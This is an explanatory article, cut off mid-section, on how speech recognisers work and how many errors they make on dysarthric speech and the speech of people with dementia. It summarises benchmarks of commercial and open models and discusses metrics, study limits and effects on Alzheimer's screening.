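# Speech recognition errors on disordered speech: evidence, causes in training data, remedies and costs

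## How does speech recognition work, and what makes speech disordered?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, usually called a recogniser, turns recorded or live speech into text. Dictation programs, automatic captions and voice assistants depend on it, and so do some people who cannot easily use a keyboard. Recognisers have become very accurate for fluent, clear speakers. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), puts the share of wrong words at around 2% for English audiobooks, 11% for telephone calls between family members and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Even without any medical condition, accuracy depends a lot on who is talking, to whom, and in what room.

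Disordered speech is speech that a medical or developmental condition has altered. It includes the slurred or weak speech of dysarthria, the slower speech of many people with dementia, the missing and mistaken words of aphasia, and the repetitions and blocks of stuttering. These conditions alter speech differently, and a recogniser has several parts that can fail separately.

### From sound to text

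A microphone delivers a long string of numbers, each measuring air pressure at one instant. Whisper, a freely downloadable recogniser from OpenAI that many studies of disordered speech use, takes in 16,000 of these numbers per second. A single number carries almost no information about a word, so the software first cuts the signal into frames. The frames are short because the mathematics of signal processing usually assumes a steady signal, and speech changes constantly but is steady enough over a few hundredths of a second (University of Edinburgh, *Speech Signal Analysis* lecture slides). Whisper's frames last 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*).

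For each frame, the software computes how much energy the sound has in each band of frequencies. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois compare this step to the inner ear, where a membrane works as a bank of mechanical filters. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The software then takes the logarithm of each energy. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time running across and frequency running up. An "s" appears as a smudge near the top, and a vowel appears as a few dark stripes lower down. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, which its original version represents as 3,000 columns of 80 numbers each.

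Next, a neural network called the encoder converts those columns into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each representing a moment of sound in its context. In Whisper, the early layers combine neighbouring frames and halve their number, leaving one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Later layers relate each moment to all the others in the segment, so the vector for a "t" also reflects the vowel before it. The network learns sound patterns from recordings paired with transcripts, so it matters a great deal whose voices the recordings contain.

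The recogniser must then turn the vectors into letters or words, but there are more vectors than letters. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the average word in natural conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames, and has about five letters. The training data does not mark where one letter ends and the next begins, and these boundaries shift as the speaker's pace changes. Most recognisers follow one of three designs, which differ in how they solve this alignment problem and in how far they take account of the text already produced.

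**CTC** (connectionist temporal classification) outputs one symbol per encoder frame, either a letter or a special blank. It then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. For the word "dinner", the frames might yield d-i-i-n-n-blank-n-e-r-r, which collapses to the right spelling; without the blank between the n's the result would be "diner". Many frame sequences collapse to the same word, and training adds up the probabilities of all of them. The probability of any one sequence A, given the sound X, is a plain product over the frames:

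P(A | X) = p(a₁ | X) × p(a₂ | X) × … × p(a_T | X)

A CTC model assigns each letter a probability that does not depend on the letters chosen before it, so its design does little to enforce correct spelling or grammar. Engineers often add a separate language model, a program that estimates how probable a string of words is, to choose among candidate transcripts.

Alex Graves introduced **the transducer** in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) to address that weakness. It keeps the blank symbol and adds a second network, the prediction network, which takes the text so far as input. A third, small network combines the prediction network's output with the current frame and produces either another letter or a blank, which moves the process on to the next frame. Because the transducer works from left to right, words can appear on the screen while the person is still talking.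 *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a dominant design in commercial live transcription.

**The encoder-decoder**, Whisper's design, has no frame-by-frame alignment at all. Its decoder produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes a fresh set of weights over the encoder's whole output, so that the relevant stretch of sound counts most. This mechanism is known as attention. The probability of the transcript is

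P(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

so every token depends on all the earlier ones as well as on the sound. The price, as Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, point out, is that the basic version cannot start until it has the whole recording, and that it is very sensitive to the recording's length.

Without the sound X, that formula is a language model, which gives the probability of each word given the words before it. A decoder therefore both matches words to the sound and predicts them from the preceding words. Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder "an audio-conditional language model", and they also trained it on the preceding transcript, hoping that context would resolve ambiguous sounds. The sound largely determines the output when speech is clear, but the decoder relies more on which words usually follow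 one another as the sound gets less clear.

*Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Aboeitta, Sharshar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the outputs of a CTC system and Whisper differ. The sentence was "The hotel owner shrugged", from TORGO, a much-used collection of dysarthric recordings. The CTC system produced "otl omner shrugg", which is not English but stays close to the sounds. Whisper produced "the hotel man", which is good English but leaves out the verb. The paper attributes Whisper's mistakes to a lack of linguistic constraints, but that is hard to reconcile with Whisper's design or with this output, since a system without such constraints would be unlikely to produce "man". In extreme cases, a decoder can produce a phrase that matches nothing in the audio, which is called a hallucination.

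Some newer recognisers use a decoder that is a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text without audio. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking that covered 86 models in March 2026, includes several of these recognisers alongside the three older designs.

More language knowledge may not always mean fewer errors. Jurafsky and Martin rate attention models as more accurate than CTC, but *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compared models across many languages and found that CTC models made the fewest errors after further training. They got a median of 12.0% of characters wrong, against 14.8% for encoder-decoders, 17.8% for language-model decoders and 28.4% for transducers. The CTC models had also been trained on more languages beforehand, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder. The only two models that shared an encoder had almost the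 same error rate before the further training (28.5% with CTC, 27.8% with a language-model decoder), which suggests that the encoder and what it has learned from speech matter more than the choice of decoder.

### What changes in the speech

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or poorly timed speech caused by damage to the nerves or brain areas that control the speech muscles. *Dysarthria in Adults*, a clinical guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), groups the signs by the part of the speech apparatus most responsible. Weak breathing causes short phrases and a voice that fades. Problems in the larynx make the voice rough, breathy, trembling or flat in pitch. Poor control of the tongue and lips blurs consonants and distorts vowels, and a soft palate that does not close lets air out through the nose. Dysarthria also affects rhythm. Some speakers are slow, others talk in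 short rushes, and some stress every syllable equally.

The causes of dysarthria include cerebral palsy, which dates from around birth, as well as stroke, Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively destroys the nerve cells that control movement. These conditions affect speech differently. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, note that speech patterns are relatively stable in cerebral palsy but often deteriorate in ALS, so a recording of a speaker with ALS may soon no longer match how that person speaks.

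How common dysarthria is depends heavily on the condition behind it. ASHA gives these ranges for adults:

| Condition | Share of people with dysarthria |
|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 44–88% |
| Acute stroke | 22–58% |
| Neuromuscular disease, including ALS | 26–62% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 40–51% |
| Traumatic brain injury, early stages | 30–86% |

The ranges are wide partly because the rate varies with the stage and severity of the illness. For the general population, Alsayegh and Masood cite an estimate of 170 people per 100,000. They also cite a rate of 70 to 100% among people with specific neurological conditions, which is higher than most of ASHA's ranges and probably describes the worst-affected groups.

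Dementia changes speech less obviously. According to earlier research reviewed in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026), people with cognitive impairment speak more slowly and quietly than healthy people of the same age, with a lower and flatter pitch, a hoarser voice and more pauses. Cohn and colleagues also studied existing recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The speakers with dementia were again slower, quieter and lower-pitched, but silence took up a smaller share of their recordings than it did among cognitively normal speakers. This may be because reading a short command aloud leaves little room for hesitating while searching for a word. Reading aloud also hides the changes in language that dementia brings in free conversation, such as vague words, repeated remarks and unfinished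 sentences. Cohn and colleagues cite a projection of 13.8 million cases of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias in the United States by 2060.

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, often a stroke, and the speech muscles may still work normally. A person with aphasia may speak clearly but say "fork" for "spoon", stop halfway through a sentence, leave out small grammatical words or produce a word that does not exist. ASHA distinguishes dysarthria by muscle weakness and aphasia by impaired language processing. Many people have both. An estimated 18 to 60% of people with the nonfluent variant of progressive aphasia also have dysarthria.

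Stuttering, which usually begins in childhood, interrupts the flow of speech. The speaker knows the word but repeats or stretches its first sound, or gets stuck in silence before saying it. Between these interruptions, the speech may sound typical.

The changes are of three kinds, and each causes problems for a different part of the recogniser. Changes in **sound** affect the encoder first. A blurred "t" or a nasal "b" produces a spectrogram unlike those paired with that letter in training, so the encoder may give it a vector that belongs to another sound.

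Changes in **timing** disrupt the alignment of sound and text. A CTC model merges repeated letters, so a stretched vowel need not cause an error. In a stuttered "b-b-bedroom", however, the gaps produce blanks, which prevent the model from merging the repeated b's. The extra letters count as errors if the human transcript records the sentence the speaker meant, but not if it records each sound. Slow speech can also cause problems outside the recogniser. Cohn and colleagues point out that voice assistants often wait only a set time for an answer and may interrupt a slow speaker.

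Changes in **language** affect the decoder because it has learned which words tend to follow others. It gives a broken-off sentence or an invented word a low probability, however clearly the person pronounces it, and may output a more likely word instead.

The three usually occur together. Dysarthria alters sound and timing, and dementia can alter all three. When the sound is poor, a decoder relies more on which words are likely, so an articulation problem can produce a wrong word that still fits the sentence grammatically.

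### Measuring the errors

The standard measure is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript made by a person and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. With S wrong words (substitutions), D missing words (deletions), I added words (insertions) and N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "turn on the bedroom light" and the recogniser writes "turn the bedroom lights on".

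| Reference | turn | on | the | bedroom | light | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | turn | – | the | bedroom | lights | on |
| Result | correct | deletion | correct | correct | substitution | insertion |

That makes three errors over five words, a WER of 60%, although anyone reading the output would know what to do. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit, because a recogniser can add any number of words. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested recognisers on noisy recordings that software had cleaned up. Whisper sometimes repeated itself in a loop until its WER passed 2,000%.

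Before counting errors, researchers usually normalise both texts by removing punctuation and capitals, writing numbers in one form, and often deleting "uh" and "um". When de Oliveira and colleagues left punctuation in, two CTC models that do not produce punctuation lost about ten percentage points of accuracy, even though they misrecognised no additional words. WERs from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies normalised their texts in the same way.

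Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. It suits languages such as Mandarin that do not put spaces between words, and it gives partial credit for words that are nearly right. The bedroom sentence has a CER of 28% (seven changes over 25 characters, counting spaces). The two measures can rank outputs differently. On the hotel sentence, "otl omner shrugg" has a WER of 100% and "the hotel man" has 50%, but their CERs are about 38% and 54%.

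Intelligibility is how well a listener understands the speech signal, and clinicians usually report it as the percentage of words the listener identifies correctly. It is close to word accuracy in speech recognition, and listeners, like recognizers, also use context to identify words. ASHA therefore lists test sentences that are hard to predict and new to the listener, and uses a separate term, comprehensibility, for understanding with help from the topic, gestures or facial expression.

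Severity is how strongly the condition affects speech, commonly graded as mild, moderate or severe. It overlaps with intelligibility, but a person can have an obviously rough, slow voice and still be easy to understand. Researchers have no common scale for these grades. The TORGO collection has eight speakers with dysarthria, and Alsayegh and Masood count two as mild, two as moderate and four as severe. They caution that these labels come with the collection and are not based on a standard clinical test. UASpeech, another widely used collection, instead sorts its speakers into four levels of intelligibility. A "severe" speaker in one study may therefore be easier to understand than a "moderate" one in another.

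## How many words do recognisers get wrong in dysarthric speech?

Off-the-shelf recognisers, which have had no further training on disordered speech, get one or two words in a hundred wrong for some people with mild dysarthria and more than half wrong for people with severe dysarthria. Both figures come from a benchmark by Alsayegh and Masood, who ran eight commercial services on the same recordings on 17 and 18 September 2025. Tests with newer models and more speakers show a similarly steep rise in errors with severity.

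### Eight commercial services in September 2025

The recordings came from the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria, who have cerebral palsy or ALS. Alsayegh and Masood kept only utterances of three or more words with a usable transcript, which left 732 of 3,154. They sent the audio to all eight services with default settings and no noise reduction. Four services were conventional recognisers, and four were multimodal language models, which are general-purpose and accept sound as well as text.

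The researchers calculated WER for each utterance, capped it at 100%, and averaged the results within each severity group. Without the cap, a single output from Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, would have added more than 150 percentage points to its group's average.

| Service | Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | conventional | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
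| Whisper large-v3 | conventional | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | conventional | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | conventional | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | multimodal | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | multimodal | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | multimodal | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | multimodal | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o had the lowest error rate on mild speech and was level with Whisper on moderate speech. On severe speech, however, AssemblyAI and Whisper both made fewer errors than all four multimodal models. A broad knowledge of language may not be enough to fill in what the sound leaves unclear, because a model can produce good English that doesn't match what was said. For example, when a speaker with severe dysarthria read "The misguided souls have lost their way", GPT-4o wrote "The soldiers have lost", with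 more than half of the words wrong or missing.

A severity label is a poor guide to how well a service will work for a particular person. Averaged over the eight services, WER was 49% for one speaker labelled severe and 78% for another. AssemblyAI got 10.5% of words wrong for one of the two moderate speakers and 27.5% for the other.

The best score for severe dysarthria, a WER of 52%, means that about five words in ten are wrong. In an invented example, a recogniser might transcribe "Please ask the nurse to bring my tablets at eight" as "Please pass the purse to bring my tables a date", losing the nurse, the tablets and the time.

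Errors evidently cluster in some sentences and leave others intact. Across all eight services, 9.9% of utterances from speakers with severe dysarthria were transcribed perfectly, while 27.8% had a WER of 100% or more. The median WER was 67%. If each word had failed independently at the group's average rate of about 62%, only about one seven-word sentence in 800 would have been perfect. For speakers with mild dysarthria, 87.2% of utterances were perfect, and for those with moderate dysarthria, 42.7% were.

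### Can a written instruction reduce the errors?

Multimodal models accept written instructions, called prompts, along with the audio. The scores in the table come from runs without a prompt. Alsayegh and Masood then tried three prompts, each asking for a word-for-word English transcript. The longest also described the speech as dysarthric and told the model not to guess at unclear words. The second left out the instruction not to guess, and the third was a two-sentence version.

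The longest prompt cut WER on severely dysarthric speech from 60.1% to 52.9% for GPT-4o and from 66.0% to 55.3% for GPT-4o Mini. The shorter prompts worked about as well, which suggests that the description of dysarthria and the warning about guessing contributed little. The prompts helped mainly by making the models switch languages less often. Without a prompt, GPT-4o produced text in another language for 38 of the 284 severe utterances, and GPT-4o Mini did so for 54. In one case, "Usually minus several buttons" became "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which resembles Welsh. With any of the prompts, the count fell to eleven or fewer.

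A rough calculation supports this explanation. If every foreign-language output had a 100% error rate, and those utterances had GPT-4o's average error rate of about 53% when transcribed in English, ending the language switching would account for about 4.5 to 6 of the 7.2 points gained. Even with the prompt, GPT-4o only matched Whisper, which had no prompt.

The Gemini models switched languages in at most two utterances under any condition. Prompts gave them no consistent benefit on severe speech, and on moderate speech the longest prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER from 22.5% to 27.1%. In Alsayegh and Masood's results, each of the three prompts lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's WER on mild speech from 7.6% to about 3.5%, although they write that prompting did not help the Gemini models at any severity.

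More detailed information about the speaker does not seem to help either. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) gave ten multimodal models the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's ratings of the speech. They used 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP), a University of Illinois project that collects and shares recordings of people with speech disabilities. None of the ten improved by more than 0.6 percentage points with the full clinical profile, and several got worse. Voxtral-Small's WER rose from 13.9% to 18.9%. It was 19.0% with the profile of someone with a different condition, and 17.0% with unrelated text of the same length. The model apparently reacted to the extra text and made no use of the clinical facts in it.

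### Limits of the benchmark

The severe group has only four people, one of whom contributed just 20 utterances. Its average could easily shift by several points with four different speakers, so small differences between services in that column mean little. The wide gap between the mild and severe groups is much more reliable.

Alsayegh and Masood also left out the recordings of TORGO's typical speakers, so the benchmark does not directly separate errors caused by dysarthria from those caused by the microphone or the sentences. The speakers with mild dysarthria provide a partial check. They used the same type of microphone and read sentences of similar length, and most services got under 4% of their words wrong. Poor recordings or difficult sentences are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 52%.

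Single-word commands such as "stop" are missing too, although people use them to control lights and other devices at home. They may be harder to recognise because they have no neighbouring words to provide context. In a small pilot with stroke patients, *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* found that Whisper made more errors on word lists than on sentences. But Alsayegh and Masood point out that command systems often choose from a short list of allowed words, which makes the task easier.

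The severity labels in TORGO may have a firmer basis than Alsayegh and Masood imply. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark that also uses TORGO, states that a speech-language pathologist assessed every speaker with dysarthria using a standard clinical test, the Frenchay Dysarthria Assessment. Still, the labels are not comparable with those in other studies. *Re-Sonance* (2026), a paper on a speech conversion system, reports a WER of 21.6% for ten people with mild dysarthria before any correction, which is closer to the WER for TORGO's moderate group than for its mild group.

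The models may also have been trained on the test material. TORGO has been public since 2012, and according to SpeechDx its texts come partly from TIMIT, an older speech collection, and from standard intelligibility tests. Three of the sentences that Alsayegh and Masood print, including "Well, he is nearly ninety-three years old", are from the Grandfather Passage, a text that speech therapists have used for decades. A model trained many times on a sentence can complete it from a few clear sounds. If that happened here, the measured error rates would be too low, and error rates on a person's own, unrehearsed sentences could be higher.

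### Newer models and more speakers

The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 scores date from September 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced those models with newer generations. Moure and colleagues did not test the commercial successors, but they ran 25 models with downloadable weights, several of them from 2026, on the SAP recordings without any training on that data. Qwen3-ASR, a 2026 recogniser, had the lowest WER at 13.4%, one percentage point better than the 14.4% of Whisper large-v3, which came out more than two years earlier, in 2023.

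Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-ASR has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Qwen3-Omni, the best of the multimodal models, has 30 billion and had a WER of 13.8%. This fits the TORGO result that general language ability did not make up for unclear sound.

The average of 13.4% is much lower than the TORGO scores mainly because most of the speech was only mildly affected. Clinicians had rated features such as imprecise consonants and breathiness from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). When Moure and colleagues grouped the recordings by average rating, 86% were at level 1 or 2.

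| Average rating | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% | 80.5% |

The error rate roughly triples between levels 2 and 3. The last row is based on ten recordings, so it shows little beyond the fact that errors are very frequent at that level. The table also slightly understates the error rates, because Moure and colleagues compared each output with two reference transcripts, one with hesitations and one without, and kept the better result.

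For single recordings, the link between severity and errors is weaker than the table suggests. The correlation between the average rating and Qwen3-ASR's WER was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.49 for the clinicians' ratings of intelligibility alone. One likely reason for the difference is that the average also counts features such as a harsh or monotonous voice.

*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) includes a larger group of severely affected speakers. The off-the-shelf recogniser Parakeet got 51.9% of characters wrong for the 26 hardest speakers, compared with 2.4% for the easiest. However, the study sorted speakers by Whisper's errors, not by a clinical rating.

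### Single causes and other languages

Error rates vary widely with the condition that causes the dysarthria, largely because some conditions tend to affect speech more severely. In the SAP recordings, Qwen3-ASR's WER ranged from 7% for people with Parkinson's disease to 33% for people with cerebral palsy.

Two studies of Parkinson's disease, unlike the TORGO benchmark, included healthy speakers. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (2025) used Google's Chirp 2, which now has a successor, to transcribe 101 descriptions of a picture. WER was 23.2% for people with Parkinson's disease and 14.5% for healthy speakers. It differed more by language, at 25.7% for French and 9.7% for English. Both comparisons use the same recordings, so part of the gap between patients and healthy speakers could come from a different mix of languages in the two groups.

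*Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease*, published in January 2025, found error rates below 15% for people with Parkinson's disease and for healthy speakers. For people with multiple system atrophy, a rarer brain disease that can resemble Parkinson's, the rate was 37.9%. The researchers attribute the higher rate to more severe dysarthria.

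In Huntington's disease, which causes involuntary movements, error rates varied widely between recognisers. *Huntington Disease Automatic Speech Recognition with Biomarker Supervision* (2026) reports a WER of 7.0% for Parakeet, 18.4% for Whisper large-v2 (an older version than the one in the TORGO test) and 30.5% for a CTC model. The test had only 47 utterances, and the ranking was different on the SAP recordings, where Parakeet did slightly worse than Whisper large-v3 (15.9% against 14.4%).

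Outside English, much of the evidence comes from individual speakers. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) tested four recognisers on one Hungarian speaker with dysarthria. The word error rate was 76% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 68% for Whisper-turbo and 65% for a recogniser that the researchers had trained on 5,000 hours of ordinary Hungarian speech. *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) measured average error rates above 70% for one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria, using three recognisers that included Whisper large-v3 and Google's Chirp 3.

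Single cases like these cannot show whether recognisers cope worse with dysarthria in Hungarian or Dutch than in English, because both speakers may be harder to understand than most. Larger tests are difficult to assemble because recordings are scarce. *CANDOR* (2026), a multilingual collection of dysarthric speech, has no test on real recordings for Hungarian, Italian or Dutch because its developers needed all the real speech in those languages for training. In that collection, only Mandarin has a clean test with more than a handful of speakers.

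## How many words do recognisers get wrong when the speaker has dementia?

Recognisers usually make fewer errors on the speech of people with dementia than on severely dysarthric speech, but clearly more than on the speech of healthy older people. In two recent studies, versions of Whisper got 15 to 32% of words wrong for speakers with dementia, depending on the task, and 5 to 14% for healthy speakers. The studies' results conflict for mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. This matters for automated screening, which aims to find people at this early stage.

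### Reading commands to Alexa

Cohn and colleagues tested the small and medium versions of Whisper on their recordings of 83 older adults reading Alexa commands. Both versions run on a laptop, so private recordings need not leave it. The word error rate averaged about 12% for the 30 cognitively normal speakers, 14% for the 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for the 25 with dementia.

The groups also differed in other ways, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants. In that model, dementia added 14 percentage points to the WER. MCI added 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

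The gap depended heavily on the recogniser. The model's coefficients imply that dementia added about 22 points with the small version of Whisper and about 6 with the medium one. The standard error is about three points, so the smaller gap is barely distinguishable from chance in a study of this size.

The effect of dementia also depended on the type of command. It added about 25 points to WER for commands that control devices, 12 for questions and 5 for reminders. Part of this difference arises because one error raises WER more in a short command. One error in "Alexa, pause" gives a WER of 50%, while one in "Alexa, add oranges and grapes to my shopping list" gives 11%. Still, people need device commands for lights and music, and repeated failures can lead them to give up on a voice assistant.

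The gap is probably wider in daily use, because Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe impairment, along with utterances that strayed from the script. Two participants with dementia had so much trouble saying the wake word "Alexa" that very few of their commands were usable.

### Loudness, voice quality and pauses

Everyone read the same words, so the gap must come mainly from sound and timing, not from vocabulary or grammar. Cohn and colleagues measured eight features of each recording and tested which differed between groups and which predicted errors.

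| Feature | Dementia compared with normal cognition | Link with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 1.5 decibels lower | quieter speech, more errors |
| Shimmer (uneven loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next) | higher | more shimmer, more errors |
| Silence as a share of the recording | 8 percentage points lower | less silence, more errors |
| Syllables per second, with pauses | 0.25 lower | none overall |
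| Syllables per second, without pauses | 0.74 lower | not in the final model |
| Average pitch | 1.9 semitones lower | none |
| Jitter (uneven pitch from one vibration to the next) | no clear difference | none overall |
| Variation in pitch | no clear difference | none |

Cohn and colleagues found that less silence was linked with more errors, the opposite of what one might expect. One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly links less silence with fewer errors, contradicting the statistical results and the rest of the discussion. The researchers suggest that speakers with dementia may pause less between "Alexa" and the command, which may make the two run together and become harder to transcribe, but they did not measure that pause separately.

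A typical difference between recordings (one standard deviation) in loudness, shimmer or silence changed the WER by only one or two points. The analysis also left out the speaker's diagnosis, so the changes linked to these features may partly reflect other effects of dementia. One candidate is slow articulation, which differed strongly between the groups, but the researchers dropped it from the final model because it overlapped too much with overall speech rate.

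### Six speaking tasks in German memory clinics

*The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2026), a larger German study, covers both reading and free speech. It describes recordings of 208 people from nine memory clinics: 83 healthy volunteers, 59 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 66 with mild to moderate dementia. Both patient groups had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. All participants did the same tasks on the same model of iPad in a quiet room.

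The researchers tested three off-the-shelf recognisers, one of each main design: Whisper large-v3 (encoder-decoder), Parakeet (transducer) and OWSM (CTC). Each cell gives the WER in percent for healthy speakers, speakers with MCI and speakers with dementia, in that order.

| Task | Whisper large-v3 | Parakeet | OWSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0 / 8.2 / 15.2 | 6.8 / 9.4 / 14.0 | 9.7 / 14.2 / 19.8 |
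| Describing a picture | 7.6 / 10.5 / 18.5 | 7.8 / 10.4 / 17.1 | 13.4 / 15.9 / 26.4 |
| Describing it again from memory | 8.4 / 15.1 / 16.9 | 10.9 / 17.5 / 21.5 | 12.1 / 23.8 / 28.8 |
| Retelling the story from memory | 10.8 / 17.7 / 25.2 | 11.7 / 19.1 / 37.4 | 15.5 / 23.3 / 35.8 |
| Naming 15 drawn objects | 10.9 / 20.2 / 23.6 | 11.1 / 20.7 / 23.8 | 26.8 / 35.3 / 38.5 |
| Naming animals for one minute | 13.9 / 21.6 / 18.9 | 20.7 / 22.9 / 24.2 | 35.4 / 39.8 / 38.8 |

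Speakers with dementia had a higher word error rate than healthy speakers on every task with every recogniser. So the gap is not limited to one type of decoder, and it also appears with a much larger version of Whisper than the ones Cohn and colleagues used.

The task affected the error rate about as much as the diagnosis did. Whisper made roughly as many errors when healthy people named animals (13.9%) as when people with dementia read a story (15.2%). A list of animals has no sentence structure to help a recogniser identify an unclear word. Braun and colleagues attribute the extra errors in the memory tasks partly to short, fragmentary answers, hesitations and long pauses.

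Animal naming is also the only task in which Whisper and OWSM made slightly more errors for speakers with MCI than for those with dementia. One possible reason is that people with dementia name fewer animals, and more common ones, which are easier to recognise.

### Does mild cognitive impairment already cause errors?

In the German recordings, WER was higher with MCI than without it in all 18 comparisons, whereas Cohn and colleagues found no difference in the Alexa recordings. MCI added between 2.6 and 4.5 points when speakers read a story, the German task closest to reading commands. The Alexa estimate does not rule out an increase that large, because it is a difference of 0.4 points with a margin of error of nearly five points either way. An earlier study of read voice-assistant commands, which Cohn and colleagues cite, found a small gap, with a WER of 22% for cognitively normal speakers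 and 27% for those with MCI.

In the German data, MCI added 9.3 points to Whisper's error rate when people had to name objects and 6.9 when they retold a story from memory. It added only 2.9 when they described a picture in their own words, about the same as for reading, so free speech alone does not explain the larger gaps. Reading commands aloud takes little memory or word-finding, so tests that use it may miss the difficulties that matter most in MCI.

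The studies also treated speakers' slips differently. Cohn and colleagues compared only utterances that matched the script. The German reference transcripts record what people said, including broken-off words, and some recordings contain brief remarks by the examiner. If people with MCI made more false starts or needed more prompting, their WER would tend to be higher.

The two studies defined their groups differently. In the Alexa study, MCI meant a score of 20 to 25 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short screening test, with no clinical diagnosis. The German study separated its groups more sharply, because its patients had a clinical diagnosis and its healthy volunteers had to have normal test results and no memory complaints. In the Alexa recordings, the groups' speech overlaps considerably. *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed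 tasks* (Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi, 2025) found that people with lower MoCA scores spoke more slowly, but by only 0.02 syllables per second for each point.

Language may also matter, since one study is in English and the other in German, and regional dialect can cause errors too. The studies have no task in common, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of language.

### Age and education

Dementia becomes more common with age, and recognisers are often less accurate for older voices, so comparing patients with younger volunteers can exaggerate the effect of dementia. In the Alexa study, the speakers with dementia were 78 years old on average and the cognitively normal speakers were 71. Age had almost no effect of its own when the statistical model included the diagnosis, but it clearly predicted errors in the analysis of voice features, which left the diagnosis out. An unadjusted analysis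 can therefore easily confuse the effects of age and dementia.

The German groups are closer in age, averaging 69, 71 and 72 years. However, their error rates are unadjusted averages, and the paper does not break down education by group. Education may affect how fluently a person reads aloud, and it affects scores on the tests that researchers use to form the groups.

In *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025) report that patients without impairment at a memory clinic in Nuremberg had an average of 12.9 years of education, compared with 11.5 years for those with dementia, although the groups were almost the same age. They also criticise the MoCA for not adjusting its scores for age and education. A healthy person with little schooling could therefore count as having MCI, which would make the MCI group in the Alexa study look more like the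 normal one.

### Can recognition errors help to detect Alzheimer's disease?

Recognition errors affect the two main types of automated screening differently. One type classifies free speech, usually a description of the "Cookie Theft" picture, a kitchen scene with a boy at a cookie jar and an overflowing sink. The other scores an existing memory test by finding the right answers in the transcript.

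Early studies of spontaneous speech found that recognition errors made classification worse. *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (2019) describes a system that distinguished dementia from memory complaints with another cause. Its accuracy fell from over 90% with human transcripts to 79% with automatic ones. Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, added artificial errors to transcripts and found that missing words harmed classification most, because they distort measures of sentence complexity.

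More recent results are mixed. *Useful Blunders* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that dementia could be classified better from transcripts with recognition errors than from professional human transcripts. *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this more widely. It classified 48 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, using 36 sets of transcripts from 18 recognisers, each run with and without fine-tuning on recordings from dementia research.

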